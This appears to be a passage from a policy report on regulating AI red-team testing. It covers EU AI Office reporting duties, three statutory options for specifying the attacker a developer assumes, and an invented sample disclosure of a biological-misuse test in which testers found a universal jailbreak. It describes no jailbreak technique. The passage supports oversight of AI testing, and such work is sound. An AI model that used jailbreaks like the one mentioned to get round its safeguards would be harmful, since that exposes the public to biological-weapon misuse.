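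Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. They give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework and a report on each model. The report describes the Security Goal, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. EU confidentiality rules cover all this information, but officials can see and question a weak choice of attacker even when the public can't.

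CSET considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere. The chapter's content would be easier to bring to the United States than that of the other two systems, because it already covers AI and several of the same companies follow it. Its supervision would be harder to copy, because the code supports binding duties in the AI Act and the AI Office reads the reports. A state that copied the wording without giving an agency the staff and the right to see unredacted documents might collect good descriptions of attackers that no official challenged.

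### Three intermediate options

Lawmakers can address the attacker in a statute without writing a full specification. The table shows how three possible rules would affect the imaginary company described earlier, which tested for biological misuse by giving five students two weeks with its public chatbot.

| Rule | What the company would have to do | Who could reject a weak attacker |
|---|---|---|
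| State the attacker assumed | Publish that it assumed a lone beginner; the test could stay the same | Nobody, though customers and critics could see the choice |
| Follow an agency's standard | Test against the attacker the agency describes | The agency, or an auditor applying its standard |
| Cover a short list of attackers | Keep the student test and add one for each other attacker on the list | An auditor or a court, if the company skipped one |

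Requiring a company to state which attacker its tests assume would take the least knowledge from legislators and interfere least with developers' methods. New York's new AI office could probably impose this duty by rule. The rule would have to require ranges for the attacker's money, time and skill, because otherwise companies could just write "sophisticated actors". Officials could also use the statements as evidence for later rules, since they would see which attackers companies considered realistic and where companies disagreed. But a company that didn't mind criticism could keep using a weak test.

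An agency's standard would remove that choice and could draw on intelligence, as the nuclear rules do. The agency could also revise it without waiting for the legislature. California's November 2026 recommendations would have the state set baseline standards, which could include an attacker, though a state agency would probably see less classified intelligence than a federal one. The White House Accord's standards, due in January 2027, would serve the same purpose only if the companies coordinated. But an agency could define too weak an attacker. Industry would have good reason to lobby for one, and outsiders would struggle to notice if the important details were secret.

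A short list of attackers could include a beginner with a public account, a specialist with fine-tuning access, a funded team holding the weights, and the model acting alone. Legislators could borrow much of the first three from NIST's draft guidance. The law should require companies to test against these attackers and report the results, but not to pass. A capable model might fail the test with the funded team no matter how carefully its developer had protected the public version, but officials would still learn how much damage a theft of the weights could do. To stop companies from preparing only for the listed attackers, the law could require each company to test against one more of its own choosing and let an agency update the list.

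These rules can be combined. A legislature could begin with disclosure and let an agency add attackers that tests must cover once it had a few years of reports to compare.

### A sample disclosure

The following disclosure is illustrative, and the company and figures are invented. It answers several of the questions on Feffer and colleagues' list.

> The test assumed that the attackers were two biology graduates without laboratory experience, who had $20,000 and eight weeks to get usable instructions for one biological weapon. Access was through paid public accounts with filters and bans active, without fine-tuning or a copy of the weights. The red team consisted of two biologists and two jailbreak specialists, who received a new account after every ban. They found one universal jailbreak after 90 hours, which the company has since blocked, and each continued working until the full 25 days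 were up. The test did not cover attackers who can retrain the model or who continue for more than eight weeks.

Two attackers working five days a week for eight weeks would put in 80 days in total, and the four testers put in 100. The testers were also more skilled, so they probably represented this attacker adequately. According to the last line, the result should not be applied to stolen weights.

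The disclosure doesn't say whether the team tried again after the company blocked the jailbreak. A regulator should ask, because the result is for safeguards the company has since changed. If the company worried that exact figures would help attackers, it could publish "under $50,000" and "about two months" and give the exact figures to the regulator.
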